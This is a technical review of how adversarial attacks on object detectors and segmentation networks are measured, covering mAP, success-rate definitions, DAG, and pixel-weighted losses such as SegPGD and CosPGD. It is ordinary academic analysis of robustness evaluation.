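AP can also stay high when the detector's output is empty. If an attack multiplied every score in the example by 0.2, the real objects would score 0.18 and 0.16 and the false boxes 0.06. The order would be unchanged, so AP would still be 1.0, but no box would reach 0.25. AP stays high in this case only if the evaluation includes low-scoring boxes. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) follows the COCO protocol and includes boxes with scores as low as 0.001 when computing mAP, but counts only boxes scoring at least 0.25 as detections. *ColorFD*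 (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a confidence threshold of 0.3 to both detection and evaluation, so under its settings the same attack would reduce AP from 1.0 to 0.

### A low mAP doesn't say what went wrong

mAP falls if objects vanish, but also if their boxes move, their labels change or confident false boxes appear. *BadDet+* (2026), on detector backdoors, gives a clear example. It compares its method with an earlier backdoor meant to make objects disappear. The earlier one left an mAP of 4.89 on a detector called FCOS and 3.75 on Faster R-CNN, which looks like near-total success. But its success rate was only 28.65% on FCOS and 44.35% on Faster R-CNN.

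Kang and Baek define a quality corruption index as the percentage fall in mAP minus the percentage fall in the number of detections. They attacked detectors with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8, minimising the sum of all detection confidences. YOLOv3-tiny, a small version of YOLOv3, lost 99.6% of its detections and 95.9% of its mAP, for an index of −3.7. EMS-YOLO, a detector whose units communicate through binary pulses, lost only 29.0% of its detections, but nearly all the remaining ones were wrong, and its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, for an index of 63.0.

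This result needs some caution because it appeared in only one of the four pulse-based detectors Kang and Baek tested, and most of it disappeared when the attack had more time to optimise. The index fell to 5.6 after 100 steps and to 0.4 with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its own step size. Kang and Baek attribute the effect to the detector, but given these figures, ten steps may also have been too few to finish removing the boxes. Either way, someone monitoring only the number of boxes would have missed the damage.

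A simple box count has the same weakness. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) divides the number of boxes after the attack by the number before it. A ratio of 0 means every box has gone, and a ratio above 1 means the attack has added boxes. But a ratio of 1 could mean that the attack had no effect, or that the detector missed every real object and reported as many false ones.

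Reporting missed objects and false boxes separately is more informative than reporting mAP alone, which doesn't show how many of each there were. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real objects that the detector misses. A false positive rate is harder to define. Nguyen and colleagues divide the false positives by the false positives plus the "true negatives", meaning objects that aren't there and that the detector doesn't report, but an image has no natural number of those. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of patches against detectors for radar images, avoids this problem by counting false positives per image. Its strongest attack made the detector miss about 41% of real objects (an FNR of 0.413) and report an average of 1.021 false positives per image.

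### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that meet a stated condition. Even for a classifier, it has two definitions. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* defines it as the percentage of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar target recognition, calculates the percentage only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and an attack reduces that to 72 without correcting any earlier mistakes. The success rate is 28% (28 of 100) by the first definition and 10% (8 of 80) by the second.

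Success rates for attacks on detectors can also include objects that the detector misses without an attack. Guo and colleagues count an aircraft as hidden if no predicted aircraft box overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.3. By that definition, one of their detectors has an "attack success rate" of 4.67% on clean images, because it misses 19 of the 407 aircraft. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), which studies detectors that combine data from several vehicles, instead uses the number of objects detected without the attack as the denominator.

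If a success rate leaves out objects that a model already missed before the attack, different models may be scored on different images, which makes them harder to compare. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests patches on vision-language models, which take images and text and here have to output a box. It counts a failure only if the model found the object when a plain grey patch of the same kind was in the image, so the rate excludes failures caused just by covering something up. On one set of street images, the weakest model localised 27.6% of objects correctly without a patch, while most of the others were well above 65%. The attack success rate for that model therefore covers a smaller and probably easier set of images. The paper also splits the failures into three groups (no usable box, a box on the patch, and a box somewhere else), which add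 up to the overall rate.

The condition for success varies even more than the denominator of the success rate. For targeted attacks on detectors, Cai and colleagues pick one object and a target class that the detector did not report anywhere in the clean image. The attack succeeds if the detector then reports the target class in the chosen object's region with an IoU above 0.3. Since the detector had not reported the target class before the attack, an existing detection can't count as a success. But the condition does not cover the rest of the image or require the original label to disappear.

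Nguyen and colleagues describe a condition for vanishing attacks that requires suppressing every box in the image. For "global disappearance", *DETOUR* requires only that the detector find none of the real objects, so an image full of false boxes could still qualify.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual measures exaggerate the danger to pedestrians. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, a person counts as missed if the detector boxes only their upper body or covers them with several small boxes. A car would probably still brake in both cases. The paper proposes a "practical" success rate, PASR, which counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

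To see how much these choices matter, suppose a detector correctly finds three people in a clean image. After an attack, no box touches the first person, a "person" box overlaps the second with an IoU of 0.4, and the third is still found correctly. There are no other boxes.

| Success condition | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every box suppressed (described by Nguyen and colleagues) | image | 0% |
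| Target label in the chosen region at IoU above 0.3 (Cai and colleagues) | image | 0% |
| No box of the same class at IoU 0.3 or more (Guo and colleagues) | object | 33% |
| No correct detection at IoU 0.5 (ASR in Cao and colleagues) | object | 67% |
| At least one person with no overlapping box (PASR in Cao and colleagues) | image | 100% |

The "strict" measure gives the highest figure here because, although its test for whether a person is hidden is strict, one hidden person is enough for the whole image to count as a success. PASR was also higher than ordinary ASR (35.34% against 30.32%) when Cao and colleagues built a patch with an existing attack on YOLOv3 and tested it on YOLOv4. Crowded images make it easier to succeed under PASR. If each person had an independent 10% chance of being hidden, an image of ten people would count as a success about 65% of the time. However, a hidden person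 who stands partly behind a detected one may not count, because the neighbour's box overlaps them.

Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the measure. Cao and colleagues compared their own attack with the earlier one, building and testing the patches on YOLOv3-tiny. Their attack left a lower mAP (3.21 against 10.83) and had a higher ASR (92.09% against 85.28%), but its PASR was lower (75.34% against 80.09%). Guo and colleagues found a similar disagreement between two attacks on a YOLOv3 variant, where the attack with the higher success rate (77.15% against 69.53%) also left the higher AP (0.2249 against 0.1722). Part of the reason may be that a box with an IoU of 0.4 counts as a detection in their success rate but as an error in their AP.

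### How much damage, or how small a budget

Fixed-budget and smallest-change attacks answer different questions, and either kind can use any of these measures. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, give a definition for each question. Let $h$ be any score for which higher is better, such as pixel accuracy. Let $\kappa$ be a yes-or-no test of the score, such as "accuracy is below 50%", which equals 1 when the answer is yes. Then

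$$h_\varepsilon(x,y) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} h(f(x+\delta),y)$$

$$R_\kappa(x,y) = \inf\big\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \kappa\big[h(f(x+\delta),y)\big]=1 \text{ for some } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

The success of an attack can be measured by the worst-case performance or by the generalised robustness radius, which is the smallest budget at which some perturbation passes the damage test. For a classifier, if the test is "the label is wrong", this is the ordinary robustness radius. The radius is zero if the clean image already passes the test. The test can also be relative, for example "accuracy is less than half what it was on the clean image".

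In practice, neither the worst-case accuracy at a given perturbation budget nor the smallest perturbation that brings accuracy below a given threshold can be computed exactly. An attack gives an upper limit on both. If a perturbation of size 0.3 lowers accuracy to 40%, the worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 40%, and the smallest perturbation that brings accuracy below 50% has size at most 0.3. A certificate gives a lower limit on both, and no attack can get below it.

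Massena and colleagues obtain their certificates from networks whose outputs can change by at most $L$ times the $\ell_2$ size of the change to the image. To change a pixel's class, an attack must close the gap between the pixel's two largest logits. Dividing that gap by $\sqrt{2}L$ gives the pixel's minimum perturbation size. In the worst case they assume, the attacker can perturb each pixel's logits separately and starts with the pixels that need the smallest perturbations. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the squares of these sizes add up. Suppose four correct pixels have minimum perturbations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The squares of the first three add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, which is the square of 0.3. A perturbation of size 0.3 can therefore make at most three pixels wrong, and pushing accuracy below 50% takes a perturbation of at least 0.3. Real attacks will usually need larger perturbations,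 since a change to the image can't alter each pixel's logits independently.

(One detail in the paper needs care. To push accuracy below $\gamma$, more than a share $1-\gamma$ of the pixels must be wrong, but the printed formula uses $\gamma$. The two agree only at one half.)

For a single image, the performance at a given budget and the budget needed to reach a given performance can be read from the same curve. Averages of the two over many images can seem to disagree. Massena and colleagues tested a network that marks polyps in medical images, measuring its false negative rate (FNR), the share of polyp pixels it misses. At a budget of 0.2, their certificate only guarantees that the FNR stays below 0.768, yet they give 0.423 as the average budget required to reach an FNR of 0.7. These figures look inconsistent, probably because the first averages the FNR across images and the second averages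 the budget. Suppose nine images lose every polyp pixel at a budget of 0.1, and a tenth image loses none until the budget reaches 3, when it loses them all. The average FNR at 0.2 is then 0.9, while the average budget needed to lose every pixel is 0.39. Because one robust image can raise the average budget a lot, a curve of performance against budget is safer than a single mean.

### Perturbation size and cost

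Budgets in different norms are hard to compare. Massena and colleagues certify 77.34% pixel accuracy on street scenes at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.17. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget lets an attacker change every value in an image by 8 grey levels. In a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which has about 3.1 million values, that change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 56 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than 300 times their budget. But an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.17 could also change a single value by 43 grey levels, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

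Other measures try to describe how visible the change is. Nguyen and colleagues list the proportion of changed pixels, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). PSNR compares the largest pixel value with the mean squared change:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

If every pixel of a greyscale image with a maximum of 255 changes by 8, the mean squared change is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 decibels. If only a quarter of the pixels change by 8, the PSNR rises to about 36 decibels, though the $\ell_\infty$ size is the same. For a given image, PSNR is the $\ell_2$ length of the change on a logarithmic scale. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure instead. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* uses the mean absolute perturbation and abbreviates it to MAP, which is easy to confuse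 with mAP.

The effort an attack requires is usually measured in time or queries. In earlier tests that Nguyen and colleagues cite, two attacks took at most 0.05 seconds per image, while four others, including Dense Adversary Generation, took from one minute to more than ten minutes. One of the two fast attacks generates its perturbations with a trained network, and its time per image presumably excludes the training.

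Query counts also depend on what the researchers include. Nguyen and colleagues give 50 to 100 queries for Dense Adversary Generation, where a query can be a request for the model's gradients. Cai and colleagues allow 5 queries in their main detector comparison and 20 for segmentation, but they count only tests of images on the hidden victim model, not gradient steps on their surrogate models. Their attack therefore needs less access to the victim, but not necessarily less computation.

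## Summing a classification loss over pixels or proposals

A segmentation network classifies every pixel, and the second stage of Faster R-CNN classifies every proposal. Xie and colleagues used this similarity to attack both kinds of model with one method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It was the first systematic formulation to cover both tasks; two other studies from about the same time covered only segmentation. DAG sums a simple classification objective over every pixel or proposal under attack. Xie and colleagues call these "targets", but this report calls them "items" to avoid confusion with targeted attacks.

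### A wrong label for every class

Let $f_c(x,n)$ be the logit of class $c$ at item $n$, and let $l_n$ be the item's correct class. DAG gives each item a wrong class $l'_n$ and minimises the sum of the differences between the two logits:

$$L(x+\delta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{l_n}(x+\delta,n) - f_{l'_n}(x+\delta,n)\big]$$

DAG chooses the wrong classes by drawing, for each image, a random permutation of the class list that leaves no class in its own place. If the permutation sends "dog" to "train", every dog pixel in that image gets "train" as its wrong label. The list for PASCAL VOC has 21 classes including background, so by this definition one object class per image has "background" as its wrong label. For a detector, that means hiding objects of that class instead of mislabelling them.

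The logit difference is closely related to cross-entropy. The cross-entropy on class $c$ is $\log\sum_k e^{f_k} - f_c$, and the first part is the same for every class, so it cancels when we subtract one cross-entropy from another:

$$f_{l_n} - f_{l'_n} = \text{CE}(l'_n) - \text{CE}(l_n)$$

Minimising the difference therefore raises the loss on the correct label and lowers the loss on the wrong one. In the earlier three-class example, the untargeted and targeted directions add up to (−1, 0, +1). DAG pushes the correct class's score down and the chosen wrong class's score up, with no push on the third. The push is equally strong however confident the network is.

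### The active set, the step and the stopping rule

The logit difference has no lower limit, so an attack on the full sum could keep improving it by pushing items that are already wrong even further. DAG avoids this with an active set $A_t$, which contains only the items that the network still classifies correctly at iteration $t$. It computes the gradient from those items and rescales it:

$$g^t = \sum_{n\in A_t}\nabla_x\big[f_{l'_n} - f_{l_n}\big],\qquad \delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \gamma\,\frac{g^t}{\|g^t\|_\infty}$$

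An item leaves the active set as soon as any wrong class has the highest logit, even if it isn't the class DAG assigned. The assigned labels steer the attack, but it can succeed without reaching them, which helps explain why other papers disagree on whether DAG is targeted. An item that becomes correct again goes back into the set. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) warns that if an attack ignores the pixels it has already flipped, some can return to the correct class within a few iterations.

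Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so each step changes the pixel value with the largest gradient by half a grey level and the others in proportion to their gradients. PGD with the sign function would change them all by the same amount. DAG has no projection step and no budget $\varepsilon$. It stops when the active set is empty, or after 200 iterations for segmentation and 150 for detection, so the only guaranteed limit on the change in any pixel value is 100 grey levels for segmentation and 75 for detection.

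The actual changes were far smaller. Xie and colleagues measured the length of the colour change at each pixel and took the root mean square over the image. On a 0-to-1 scale, the average was 0.0029 for FCN-VGG, a segmentation network, and 0.0015 for a Faster R-CNN detector, or about 0.74 and 0.38 of a grey level. Both networks build on VGG, a 16-layer image classifier. The attack took 54 iterations on average for FCN-VGG and 41 for Faster R-CNN, and fewer than 1% of images still had correctly classified items at the iteration limit. DAG neither fixes a perturbation budget nor searches for the smallest change, so the size of the perturbation depends on when the attack stops. This makes its scores hard to compare directly with those of attacks that do either.

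### Why the detector attack needed 3,000 proposals

Choosing what to sum over is easy for segmentation because the set of pixels is fixed, but a detector's proposals depend on the image. An attack that succeeds on every proposal from the clean image may still fail, because the region proposal network produces a different set for the perturbed image and the second stage may classify those correctly.

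Xie and colleagues dealt with this by attacking a much denser set of proposals. They raised the IoU threshold for NMS in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which kept more near-duplicates and increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000.

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels have an IoU of 0.70 when one is shifted sideways from the other by about 18 pixels, and 0.90 when the shift is about 5 pixels. With a threshold of 0.70, NMS discards the lower-scoring box unless the two are at least about 18 pixels apart. With a threshold of 0.90, it can keep both when they are only about 5 pixels apart. A new proposal on the perturbed image is then likely to fall within a few pixels of one that the attack has already handled, so the network will probably misclassify it too.

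Of the 3,000 proposals, DAG attacks only those that have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and for which the network gives that object's class a confidence above 0.1. In tests on two smaller detectors, mAP after the attack fell as the NMS threshold rose, which supports the explanation, though attacking the denser proposal sets also took more iterations.

DAG uses the extra proposals as a workaround because its loss targets only the classification of proposals and has no term for the objectness scores or box coordinates that determine which proposals the second stage receives.

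### What the 2017 results show

| Network | Measure | Clean | After DAG | After the shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | mIoU | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN-VGG | mIoU | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZF-07 | mAP | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-07 | mAP | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-0712 | mAP | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

Each network's name includes its underlying classifier and, for the detectors, the years of the PASCAL VOC training data. Xie and colleagues tested the segmentation networks on 736 images and the detectors on 4,952.

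The last column is a control in which Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image. Shuffling keeps every value, so the perturbation has the same size in any of the usual norms, but it did almost no damage. The damage therefore comes from the perturbation's pattern, not its size. Outperforming shuffled noise is a weak test of an attack, though, and it doesn't show whether a better objective would have needed a smaller perturbation. None of these networks had any defence, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

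In a footnote, Xie and colleagues say that, for simplicity, they did not attack items whose correct class is background. This may explain why the segmentation scores all stopped near 4%. A network that scores zero IoU on all 20 object classes but keeps a background IoU of 86% has an mIoU of 86/21, or 4.1%. If so, DAG removed nearly all correct predictions on the pixels it attacked, and the remaining score came from background pixels.

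The paper also concludes that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks, arguably because an image contains far more possible boxes than pixels. Its iteration counts support this for the smaller networks, where attacking the detector took 47 iterations and the segmentation network 32, but not for the VGG networks, where the detector took 41 and the segmentation network 54.

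### Averaging the cross-entropy instead

Most early attacks on segmentation were simpler than DAG and maximised the training loss, which is the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. This loss needs no wrong labels or active set, and any attack written for a classifier can use it unchanged.

Arnab and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, covering eight segmentation architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. To compare networks with different clean scores, they reported an IoU ratio, the IoU on attacked images divided by the IoU on clean ones. A single FGSM step with a budget of 32 grey levels reduced PSPNet's ratio to 2.5% on Cityscapes but 27.9% on PASCAL VOC. Their iterative attacks were short compared with DAG, which could run for 200 iterations. They used a rule from image classification that gives one iteration at a budget of 0.25, five at 4 and 36 at 32.

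More iterations help, but the loss itself is also a problem. As in the three-class example, its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of that class. This magnitude is 0.99 for a pixel that the attack has already caused to be misclassified, with $p_y = 0.01$, but about 20 times smaller, 0.05, for a pixel that the network still classifies correctly with $p_y = 0.95$.

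The other logits follow the same pattern. For $C$ classes, *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* bounds the length of the whole gradient with respect to a pixel's logits $u$:

$$\frac{C}{C-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u \text{CE}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

The squared length is $(1-p_y)^2$ from the correct class plus the sum of $p_k^2$ over the wrong classes, which share a total probability of $1-p_y$. That sum is smallest when they share it equally, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows from $p_k^2 \le p_k$. Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls, so the pixels that are most wrong have the most influence on the next step.

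The upper bound can be tightened. The sum of squares is largest when one wrong class has all the remaining probability, so it is at most $(1-p_y)^2$, and the length of the gradient always lies between $1-p_y$ and $\sqrt{2}(1-p_y)$. The gradient also levels off as the misclassification worsens. Its correct-class component is only about twice as large for a pixel with $p_y$ near 0 as for one with $p_y = 0.5$, so the pixels that contribute little are mainly those the network classifies correctly and confidently.

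With two classes, the strength of the push on the correct class's logit, before any averaging or rescaling, is:

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | DAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

### Why the sign function doesn't rescue it

These differences in strength matter even though PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, because each image pixel affects many predictions and PGD takes the sign after adding up their gradients. If each pixel affected only its own prediction, the differences wouldn't matter.

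Suppose that raising one input value would increase the loss at a misclassified pixel with $p_y = 0.01$ and decrease it at ten correctly classified pixels with $p_y = 0.95$, and that all eleven sets of logits are equally sensitive to the change. The misclassified pixel contributes +0.99 to the gradient, and the ten correct pixels together contribute −0.50. The sum is positive, so PGD raises the value, which makes the ten correct pixels harder to misclassify. PGD would lower the value only if there were at least 20 such correct pixels.

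In a real network, some logits are more sensitive to the image than others, and the bounds don't account for this. Croce and colleagues write the full gradient as a sum over pixels, in which the loss's derivative with respect to each logit multiplies that logit's gradient with respect to the image. A correctly classified pixel whose logits react strongly to the image could therefore still outweigh a misclassified one. The bounds show which pixels the loss weights more heavily, but experiments are needed to measure how much this slows an attack.

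### A useless change can raise the loss more than a damaging one

The mean loss can rise without any new errors, as the earlier 100-pixel example showed. It can also rise less when an attack does cause errors. Take a two-class image of 100 pixels and compare two changes:

| Change to ten pixels | Increase in mean loss | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-class probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.46 | 0 |
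| Correct-class probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 |

The useless change adds more than eleven times as much to the loss, partly because it is much bigger. It moves the difference between the two logits by 4.6, while the other change moves it by only 0.8. But even when the difference moves by the same amount, the lost pixels add about twice as much loss.

Gu and colleagues observed this during attacks. They split the mean loss into the parts from correctly and wrongly classified pixels, then tracked both while running PGD against an adversarially trained PSPNet. The wrongly classified pixels contributed most of the loss. PGD still makes progress, though slowly, because the small effect of the correctly classified pixels accumulates over many steps.

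A better optimiser doesn't remove the problem. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, compared average cross-entropy with five attacks that change how much weight each pixel gets. All six used APGD for 300 iterations. Against one adversarially trained network on PASCAL VOC, which labels 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean images, they left these accuracies:

| Budget (grey levels) | Average cross-entropy | Strongest of the other five |
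|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| 8 | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 30.7% |

The paper's own attack gave the strongest results at budgets of 8 and 12, but the best older alternative was within a percentage point of it both times (73.0% and 31.5%). This pattern fits the gradient-based explanation. At a budget of 4, most pixels are still classified correctly, so few misclassified pixels can distort the step and the choice of loss hardly matters. At 12, the attack with cross-entropy has caused about half the pixels to be misclassified, but it leaves many others correct that a different loss would have flipped.

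### Were segmentation networks harder to fool?

Matyasko and colleagues write that these early attacks created a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers, but citing Arnab and colleagues for this is a stretch. Arnab and colleagues use "inherent robustness" to compare segmentation networks with one another, and they recommend those with residual connections or multiscale processing. They also found that every network lost at least 9% of its IoU at a budget of a quarter of a grey level. Gu and colleagues give a narrower basis for the belief, citing tests where perturbations built for one network or image scale did little harm to another.

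An experiment by Arnab and colleagues shows that a model can appear robust because the attack's objective is weak. CRF-RNN is a segmentation network with an extra stage, called a conditional random field, that encourages similar or nearby pixels to take the same label. It held up much better against untargeted attacks than FCN8s, the network it builds on. Making the output smoother didn't increase robustness, which counts against the obvious explanation that smoothing protects the network.

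The networks' confidence explained the result better. CRF-RNN gave its top class an average probability of 99.1%, against 95.2% for FCN8s. At those probabilities, the loss gradient on a correctly classified pixel's top logit has a magnitude of 0.009 for CRF-RNN and 0.048 for FCN8s. Targeted attacks, whose loss starts high on a confident network, did about equally well against both. FGSM perturbations computed on FCN8s also fooled CRF-RNN better than those computed on CRF-RNN itself. CRF-RNN's high confidence had made its gradient less useful to the attacker without making the network harder to fool.

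A few more attack steps were enough to show that ordinary networks were not robust. Gu and colleagues ran PGD on the average cross-entropy with a budget of 8, and ten iterations cut a normally trained PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes from 73.98 to 0.96. Arnab and colleagues' rule allows only one iteration at a budget of a quarter of a grey level, but Matyasko and colleagues ran 300 at that budget, also on the average cross-entropy, and cut another PSPNet's mIoU from 68.6 to 12.9.

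Results on defended networks were more misleading. Gu and colleagues attacked several adversarially trained versions of PSPNet on Cityscapes, varying the number of attack iterations and again using average cross-entropy and a budget of 8. Two of the versions below were trained on PGD images made with three or seven steps. The third, DDC-AT, is an earlier defence that adds extra branches to the network during training.

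| Defence | Clean mIoU | 10 iterations | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step PGD training | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.30 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| DDC-AT | 71.86 | 24.40 | 20.90 | 17.93 | 12.97 |
| Seven-step PGD training | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.80 |

Three-step training looks like the best of the three defences after ten attack iterations but is clearly the worst after 100, so anyone who stopped at ten would overestimate its robustness and choose the wrong defence. Seven-step training loses little between 10 and 100 iterations, so a slow decline isn't inherent to segmentation, and a short attack can't show which networks will collapse under a longer one.

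"Harder to fool" can mean that an attack needs more optimisation or that it needs a larger perturbation. Segmentation attacks do seem to need more optimisation, since they have to change a very large number of predictions at once with a shared perturbation. They don't necessarily need a larger perturbation. In Halmosi and Jelasity's example, a change of less than a third of a grey level made 99% of pixels wrong, which suggests that attacks on normally trained networks don't need a larger one.

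Matyasko and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues as showing that segmentation models are as vulnerable as classifiers, but Gu and colleagues tested only segmentation networks. To compare the two kinds of model directly, one would first have to decide how many wrong pixels are equivalent to one wrong label.

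## Losses that concentrate on pixels still classified correctly

Average cross-entropy gives its largest gradients to pixels that the network already gets wrong. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several replacements that shift the attack towards the pixels that are still right. Most of them keep the cross-entropy gradient of each pixel and multiply it by a weight $w_i$. If $p_i$ is the probability that pixel $i$ gives its correct class, the attack follows the sign of

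$$g = \sum_i w_i\,\nabla_x(-\log p_i)$$

Plain cross-entropy gives every pixel a weight of 1. If pixel $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the network assigns probability $p_i$ to its correct class, the gradient of its loss with respect to that class's logit has size $w_i(1-p_i)$. PGD keeps only the sign of the summed gradient, so only the ratios between the pixels' weights matter.

### Switching off the wrong pixels

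The bluntest option is to give a weight of 1 to every pixel that is still right and 0 to every pixel that is wrong. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* calls this masked cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCE}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

Here $u$ is the pixel's list of logits and $y$ is its correct class. DAG's active set also limits the loss to pixels still classified correctly, but DAG uses a logit difference instead of the cross-entropy.

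With two classes, a pixel's masked loss rises to 0.69 as the attack brings it to the point of flipping, then drops to zero once it flips. The image that maximises this loss would therefore be one in which every pixel is still just barely classified correctly. To avoid this, Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when they compute the gradient, and not when the optimiser checks whether the loss has risen.

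A mask can also make an attack oscillate. Suppose one input value $v$ affects two pixels, each with two possible classes. The correct logit leads the wrong one by $1-v$ at pixel A and by $2+v$ at pixel B, so both pixels are classified correctly at $v=0$. Pixel A is less certain, so its loss has the larger gradient, and a step of 1.5 raises $v$ to 1.5. Pixel A is now misclassified, and the mask drops it from the loss. The next step follows pixel B's gradient alone and lowers $v$ back to 0, where pixel A is classified correctly again. The attack keeps alternating between one error and none. Under plain cross-entropy, pixel A's gradient at $v=1.5$ would still point upwards, with a magnitude of 0.62 against 0.03 for pixel B's opposing gradient, so pixel A would stay misclassified.

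SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to avoid this by phasing the wrong pixels back in. It gives right pixels a weight of $1-\lambda$ and wrong pixels a weight of $\lambda$. At iteration $t$ of $T$,

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

At the first iteration $\lambda$ is zero and the loss is masked cross-entropy. By the last iteration $\lambda$ is almost one half, so correctly and incorrectly classified pixels have nearly equal weight. Gu and colleagues also tried logarithmic and exponential schedules with the same endpoints, which worked about as well as the linear schedule. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 gave weaker attacks than the linear schedule.

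A single-step attack uses only $\lambda=0$ and has no later step in which flipped pixels could become correct again. On PASCAL VOC, this one-step version reduced the mIoU of an ordinary PSPNet to 30.80, compared with 36.76 for FGSM. On an adversarially trained PSPNet, the scores were much closer, at 53.98 and 55.33. With 100 steps, SegPGD reduced the mIoU of a network trained on three-step PGD images to 9.67, while PGD with plain cross-entropy reduced it to 13.89. For a network trained with seven steps, the scores were 16.20 for SegPGD and 16.97 for PGD.

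The schedule has its own drawbacks. It depends on the planned length of the attack, so at iteration 10 the value of $\lambda$ is 0.45 in a ten-step run but 0.045 in a hundred-step run. Late in any run, SegPGD becomes close to plain cross-entropy, so the weaknesses it was meant to fix return. A pixel's weight also still jumps when its classification flips. With two classes, early in the attack, a pixel whose true class has probability 0.51 gets almost full weight, while pixels at 0.49 and 0.0001 get the same very small weight.

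Croce and colleagues also have a class-balanced version of the masked loss, aimed at mIoU through the bound given earlier. It divides each pixel's masked loss by $N_y$, the number of training pixels in that pixel's correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCE-Bal}} = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

The balanced loss sacrifices some reduction in pixel accuracy for a larger reduction in mIoU. On UPerNet, a segmentation network adversarially trained on PASCAL VOC, it lowered mIoU to 38.4 at a budget of 8 grey levels, compared with 40.6 for the unbalanced masked loss, but left more pixels correctly classified (77.4% against 74.0%). At a budget of 4, the balanced loss was weaker on both measures. It also inherits the mask's tendency to oscillate.

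### Weights that fall gradually

CosPGD avoids the jump by weighting each pixel by how closely its prediction agrees with the correct label. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, measure agreement by the cosine similarity between the pixel's list of class probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest:

$$w = \frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{e}_y}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert_2\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_y\rVert_2} = \frac{p_y}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert_2}$$

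The dot product equals $p_y$, and the label vector $\mathbf{e}_y$ has length 1. A pixel classified correctly with high confidence gets a weight near 1, and one misclassified with high confidence gets a weight near 0. The weight follows no schedule. It also requires no test of whether the pixel is classified correctly, so it can be used for outputs that have no such test, such as optical flow, where a network estimates the motion at each pixel.

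The cosine weight depends on both $p_y$ and how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. For example, suppose there are 21 classes and a pixel has $p_y=0.3$. If the other 20 classes share the remaining probability equally, the pixel is still classified correctly and its weight is 0.89. If one wrong class has all of the remaining probability, the pixel is misclassified and its weight is 0.39. A weight based only on $p_y$ would be the same in both cases.

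The printed update differentiates the whole product of weight and cross-entropy. With two classes, that product is zero at $p_y=1$, peaks near $p_y=0.41$ and falls towards zero as $p_y$ approaches zero. Following the update exactly would raise a confidently wrong pixel's $p_y$ towards 0.41, leaving the pixel misclassified but close to being classified correctly again. The calculations below avoid this by treating the weight as a constant within each step.

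Croce and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares each distribution with their midpoint and averages the two results. When one distribution is a single correct label, the formula simplifies until only $p=p_y$ is left:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JS}} = \log 2 - \tfrac12\big[(1+p)\log(1+p) - p\log p\big]$$

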